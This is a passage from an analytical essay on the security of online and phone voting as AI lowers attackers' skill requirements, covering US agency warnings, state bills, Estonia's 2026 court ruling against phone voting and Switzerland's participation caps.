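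American government bodies have mostly reached the same view. Verified Voting (2026), a nonprofit that opposes online ballot return, cites warnings from the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the Senate Intelligence Committee, as well as a joint assessment by four federal agencies. This agreement is impressive, but some of the warnings are ten years old, and later reports partly rely on earlier ones. The warnings also concern the United States, which has no national smart ID card and no certification standards for online ballot return.

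The signatories consider what an attacker could do rather than how likely an attack is. They already found online voting unacceptable, so for them AI only makes it more urgent to stop. Many governments accept online ballots from small groups of voters because they think an attack is improbable. It was improbable partly because it required skill. AI reduces the skill required, so it matters most to people who never accepted the signatories' conclusion.

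### Voters with a worse alternative

The case for limited online voting is strongest for people who can't easily use paper ballots. A soldier's ballot may arrive after the deadline. A blind voter may need someone else to read and mark the ballot, and so lose the right to vote in secret. The National Federation of the Blind in the United States and the Organisation of the Swiss Abroad have both campaigned for online ballot return. Comparing online voting with a well-run polling station makes little sense for voters who can't reach one.

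The four agencies rate online return as high-risk even with safeguards, but acknowledge that some people can't print, sign and post a ballot without significant difficulty. They advise limiting online return to voters who have no other way to get a ballot counted. NIST, one of the four, was stricter in its 2022 report on voters with disabilities. It left online return out of its recommendations because of unsolved problems with security, privacy and ballot secrecy.

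Bradley Tusk's Mobile Voting Project wants to go much further. Its chief executive, Nix (2026), argues in *Mail-in ballots are still under attack* that phone voting can protect access to the ballot, and that the technology can now safely be expanded to many more voters and cities. The threat to postal voting has since partly receded. The US Supreme Court rejected President Trump's attempt to restrict it in the 2026 midterms, and by mid-October he was urging people to vote by mail, according to Alaska Beacon's *On the campaign trail for Republicans, Trump changes course* (2026). A later restriction could still succeed, but political threats to postal voting are not evidence that phone voting is secure.

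The campaign also cites pilots as evidence. *Voting By Phone Is Already Here* (Winters, 2026), a hostile article by a conservative commentator, reports the campaign's count of 330 jurisdictions that have piloted mobile voting since 2018. Appel, the lead critic of VoteSecure, notes on the Princeton CITP site that the project's past and current pilots used ordinary systems with no way to verify votes. The pilots can show that people like voting by phone and that the service stayed up, but they can't rule out that someone changed votes. They also provide almost no evidence about VoteSecure, which they didn't use.

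Swiss and Estonian officials have a stronger record, because their voters can check their votes and outsiders can examine the code. But Estonian officials offer online voting to all voters, not only those who struggle with paper ballots, and more than half of those who voted in 2023 did so online. They justify online voting as a convenience for everyone, so their system needs better security than one justified by hardship.

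### Lost postal votes and altered online votes

Postal voting often fails in small ways, with ballots arriving late, going missing or lacking a signature. Online return could save many of these votes, but it would also bring a small chance of a much larger loss.

The four agencies compare the risks of postal and online ballots. To tamper with postal ballots, someone has to get hold of each one, change it and put it back in the mail. This limits how many ballots they can change, and careful records of who handled the ballots limit it further. An attacker who intercepts online ballots can work from anywhere in the world and change large numbers in seconds. The agencies also warn that many online systems digitally link the voter's identity to the ballot, whereas a postal ballot travels in a separate envelope.

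They rate sending voters a blank ballot online as low-risk, helping them mark it on a screen as moderate-risk, and returning it online as high-risk. A voter abroad can avoid the high-risk step by downloading the ballot, marking it, printing it and posting it back. This removes half of the postal delay and leaves a paper ballot that the voter has seen. It doesn't help people without a printer, and a blind voter may be unable to check the printout alone.

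How much risk of attack is acceptable depends heavily on how many ballots the alternative to online return would lose. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20,000 citizens live abroad. Online return loses 0.5% of their ballots (100) to technical faults, and a successful attack changes a quarter of them (5,000). Dividing the number of votes that online return saves compared with the alternative by 5,000 gives the chance of a successful attack at which the benefit disappears.

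| Alternative to online return | Ballots lost without it | Ballots saved by it | Attack chance per election that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post in both directions | 600 (3%) | 500 | 10% |
| Download, then return by post | 300 (1.5%) | 200 | 4% |
| No usable alternative | 20,000 (100%) | 19,900 | None |

If the chance of a successful attack is 1%, online return does better on average in every case. If AI raises that chance to 8%, online return still does better than sending ballots by post both ways, but worse than having voters download a ballot and post it back. For people who otherwise couldn't vote, online return remains better whatever the attacker's skill. The agencies' exception for these voters is therefore easy to defend, provided officials keep it narrow.

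These averages make online return look safer than it is, for two reasons. First, a changed vote does twice the damage of a lost one, because it takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to another. Counting each changed vote as two lost votes lowers the thresholds to 5% and 2%. Second, attackers choose which candidate to help, whereas postal losses aren't aimed at either side. If voters abroad split 60–40, losing 600 ballots at random reduces the leading candidate's margin by about 120 votes. Switching 5,000 votes moves the margin by 10,000. An election authority could reasonably prefer a system that loses more votes on average if it is much less likely to elect the wrong person.

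Neither postal nor online voting is clearly better at preventing coercion. A controlling relative can watch someone fill in a ballot on paper at home or on a phone. Estonia's online voters can replace such a vote later, which postal voters usually can't do. Polling booths don't fully prevent vote buying either, because voters can photograph their ballots for a buyer, as a reader of the Princeton CITP statement pointed out. The main difference is again scale, since a buyer can automate the collection of digital proofs.

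### Bills in American states

Several recent American bills would extend online voting to people who have other ways to vote. Maryland's House Bill 1066 would let certain voters return marked ballots over the internet in municipal elections. In February 2026, Verified Voting and the Brennan Center both wrote to the committee considering the bill, asking members to reject it. Verified Voting relied on the official warnings. The Brennan Center added that federal agencies had cut their support for election offices, and that an untested technology would give new material to people who already want to discredit elections.

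In June, Winters found Maryland still on the Mobile Voting Project's list of active campaigns, along with Colorado, Minnesota, New Jersey, Vermont and New York City. That suggests the bill had not settled the matter in Maryland. The Minnesota bill, HF4962, would add phone voting to state election law and let voters use it wherever a local jurisdiction authorises it. Two matching bills in New Jersey, S4163 and A4960, would create a pilot for municipal elections.

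Starting online voting with municipal elections is less cautious than it looks. A town council matters less than a parliament, and foreign governments have little interest in it, but an attacker needs far fewer votes to change the result, as Ontario's narrow council races show. Voters' checks on their own ballots are least likely to expose a fraud that small. AI also makes it cheaper to attack many small elections at once. A pilot restricted to voters with no other way to vote would be safer than one open to a whole town.

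The bills also differ from the agencies' advice in timing, because the advice is for officials who already have to accept online ballots. It explains how to reduce the danger, for example by opening emailed ballots on a separate computer and printing each one. The agencies say these measures don't change the high-risk rating, so a legislature would be wrong to treat them as a way to make online voting safe.

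### Does AI help defenders enough?

AI can help both attackers and the owners of voting systems find flaws, so its effects might cancel out. In the election field, the Brennan Center came closest to this argument when it argued for calm in April 2026. It cited security experts with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, who said human researchers could have found the same flaws as the model. It also asked Anthropic to consider extending its protection programme to any software that elections depend on.

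Two months earlier, however, the Brennan Center had told Maryland's legislators that nobody could yet secure online ballot return. The two positions are consistent because its calm about AI rests mainly on paper records. Nobody prominent in the debate appears to argue that AI makes online voting safe enough on balance.

The remark about human researchers implies that AI has not made older defences obsolete, since they were built against flaws of the same kind. But if people could have found the flaws and hadn't, a shortage of skilled labour had kept them hidden, and attackers benefit from the end of that shortage as much as defenders do.

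AI could still plausibly help defenders protect a central server, because the server's owner can find and repair flaws before the election. Swiss Post has the money and the legal duty to do this work, but a small vendor that sells to fifty towns may have neither. AI helps the election authority much less with voters' own devices, which the authority can't inspect or repair. It also doesn't give voters proof that a phone changed their vote. The argument that AI helps defenders is therefore strongest for the parts of an election that were already the easiest to protect.

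### The Estonian ruling on phone voting

In November 2026, Estonia's Supreme Court faced the narrower question of whether people who can already vote online by computer should also be able to vote by phone. Parliament had made this legally possible in 2024. The app was ready by September 2025, but officials left it out of that autumn's local elections. Lepik (2025), a product manager at RIA, the state agency that runs the voting servers, explained the dilemma in slides titled *Mobiiliga ei saa hääletada, sest mobiiliga saab hääletada* ("You can't vote by phone because you can vote by phone"). He reported that developers had solved the technical problems and that the public had tried the app. His arguments against phone voting were that audits would be hard to substantiate, that it would depend on technology giants, and that phone users could check their votes less fully than computer users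 can.

An Estonian voter went to court to demand phone voting. In 2025 Estonia's Supreme Court ruled that the law gives the National Electoral Committee wide discretion and gives voters no right to insist on phone voting. On 29 October 2026 the committee approved voting apps for Android phones and iPhones. Its chair, Ingrid Kullerkann, said that most members considered the risks sufficiently reduced, according to InternetUA.

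Märt Põder, an election observer, and the association Ausad Valimised ("Fair Elections") challenged the decision. On 27 November the court upheld their complaint in part and annulled permission for phone voting, finding that the committee had made serious errors in weighing the issues. The court's press release, which Tähismaa reprints, gives these reasons:

- A state that hands a private company a large part of a public task must supervise it as closely as the task deserves, and distributing the voting app is an important part of running an election.
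- Google and Apple would publish the app under their own standard terms, outside Estonian law, and the court thought it unrealistic for Estonia to enforce its election rules against them.
- Even the election auditor could check the distributed apps only partially, and a store might change an app for commercial or malicious reasons.
- Phone voting would raise turnout only slightly, and the committee had not shown that this outweighed the risks.

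News reports differ on whether AI was also a reason for the ruling. Daily Baltic's *Court blocks mobile voting in Estonia’s 2027 parliamentary elections* (2026) attributes the ruling to the app stores and doesn't mention AI. Nasz Dziennik's *Estonia* (2026), a report from the Polish news agency PAP, lists the development of AI among the court's reasons for calling phone voting risky. The Polish report is right that the court cited AI, but gives it too much prominence. The release mentions AI in only one sentence, which says that people produce fake voting apps in large numbers and that AI is increasing the danger. The main reason was the lack of control over the app stores, and the court would probably have ruled the same way without the point about AI.

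The court sensibly treated the voting app differently from the app that voters use to check their vote. It thought app stores could distribute the checking app because that app has a secondary role. This also has a practical advantage, because a voter who downloads the voting app from the state's website and the checking app from Google depends on two distributors, and an attacker would have to corrupt both. If both apps came from the same store, one company could undermine the vote and the check on it.

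Another part of the court's reasoning is harder to apply consistently. The court said that the risks need not come true to damage trust, because an election doesn't look honest unless interference with the voting app is practically impossible. Computer voting would fail that test too, because home computers can have malware. The court kept computer voting because the law requires it on the most common operating systems where technically feasible, and because a large share of voters use it. It also stood by its earlier rulings on online voting in general. In effect, the court accepted the known risk of a method many voters depend on, but wouldn't add a new risk for little benefit.

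The ruling is much stricter than the court's treatment of a similar worry after an election. In 2011 Paavo Pihelgas asked for all online votes to be annulled, and the Estonian Supreme Court dismissed his complaint in *Constitutional judgment 3-4-1-4-11*. His case involved malware that blocked votes for disfavoured candidates. The court reasoned that if voters knowingly infected their own computers with it, their rights had not been violated. It also refused to annul the results merely because other voters might have had a similar virus without knowing it.

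A plausible risk can be enough to stop a new way of voting before an election, but overturning a result afterwards requires establishing a violation that significantly affected the result or could have done so. This stricter standard is reasonable, since otherwise any losing party could overturn an election with a theory. But malware that changes votes may leave little evidence, and AI makes such malware easier to write. Decisions made before the election therefore matter more than the right to complain later.

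In October 2025, in response to another complaint from Põder, the court ruled that officials had broken the law by failing to publish the source code before a trial vote, according to Riigikohus' *e-hääletamise lähtekood tuleb avaldada enne proovihääletust* (2025). It saw no reason to think that the delay had affected the trial or the legality of online voting. Such a ruling doesn't change any result, but it puts pressure on officials to publish the code in time for outsiders to review it.

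### Swiss limits on participation

Switzerland caps the number of people who may vote online, at 10% of the national electorate and 30% of a canton's, rather than trying to settle whether online voting is safe enough for everyone. The federal government set these limits by ordinance, so it can raise them without a new act of parliament. From February 2027, about 66% of voters in Graubünden will have access to online voting. This is presumably within the cantonal limit, because people there register for the service first and the limit counts only those who do.

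The cap limits the damage an attacker can do. Each switched vote changes the margin by two votes, so the largest lead an attacker can overturn is twice the online share of the vote multiplied by the share of online votes switched.

| Online share of all votes | Lead at risk if an attacker switches 1% of online votes | Lead at risk if an attacker switches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, the Swiss national limit | 0.2 points | 1 point |
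| 30%, the limit for a canton | 0.6 points | 3 points |
| 51.2%, Estonia in 2023 | 1 point | 5.1 points |
| 100%, an Ontario municipality without paper ballots | 2 points | 10 points |

The Swiss rows are based on the assumption that online voters turn out at the same rate as everyone else. For most votes, the cap protects the result even if every other safeguard fails, though a very close referendum would remain exposed. The cap is as effective against a novice with an AI agent as against a foreign intelligence service, because it limits how many votes either could attack.

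Citizens abroad and people with disabilities don't count towards Switzerland's limits, so the online share can exceed 10%. The exemption and the American agencies' advice rest on the same reasoning, that these voters have the weakest alternatives to voting online. Switzerland sets far more conditions than the United States, though. Cantons need federal permission for their trials, and the system must go through the Federal Chancellery's outside reviews. About thirty American states accept online ballots from similar groups without any federal standard for the voting systems.

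These reviews affect how fast online voting can grow. The flaws that researchers found in 2019 stopped the trials for four years, and Basel-Stadt suspended its own trial after losing the key to its votes in 2026. But other cantons are expanding theirs, which brings them closer to the caps. When they get there, the federal government will have to decide whether to raise the caps. A few more years without a known attack would be weak grounds for raising them. Much stronger grounds would be evidence that most voters compare their return codes and that cantons can recover from a lost key.
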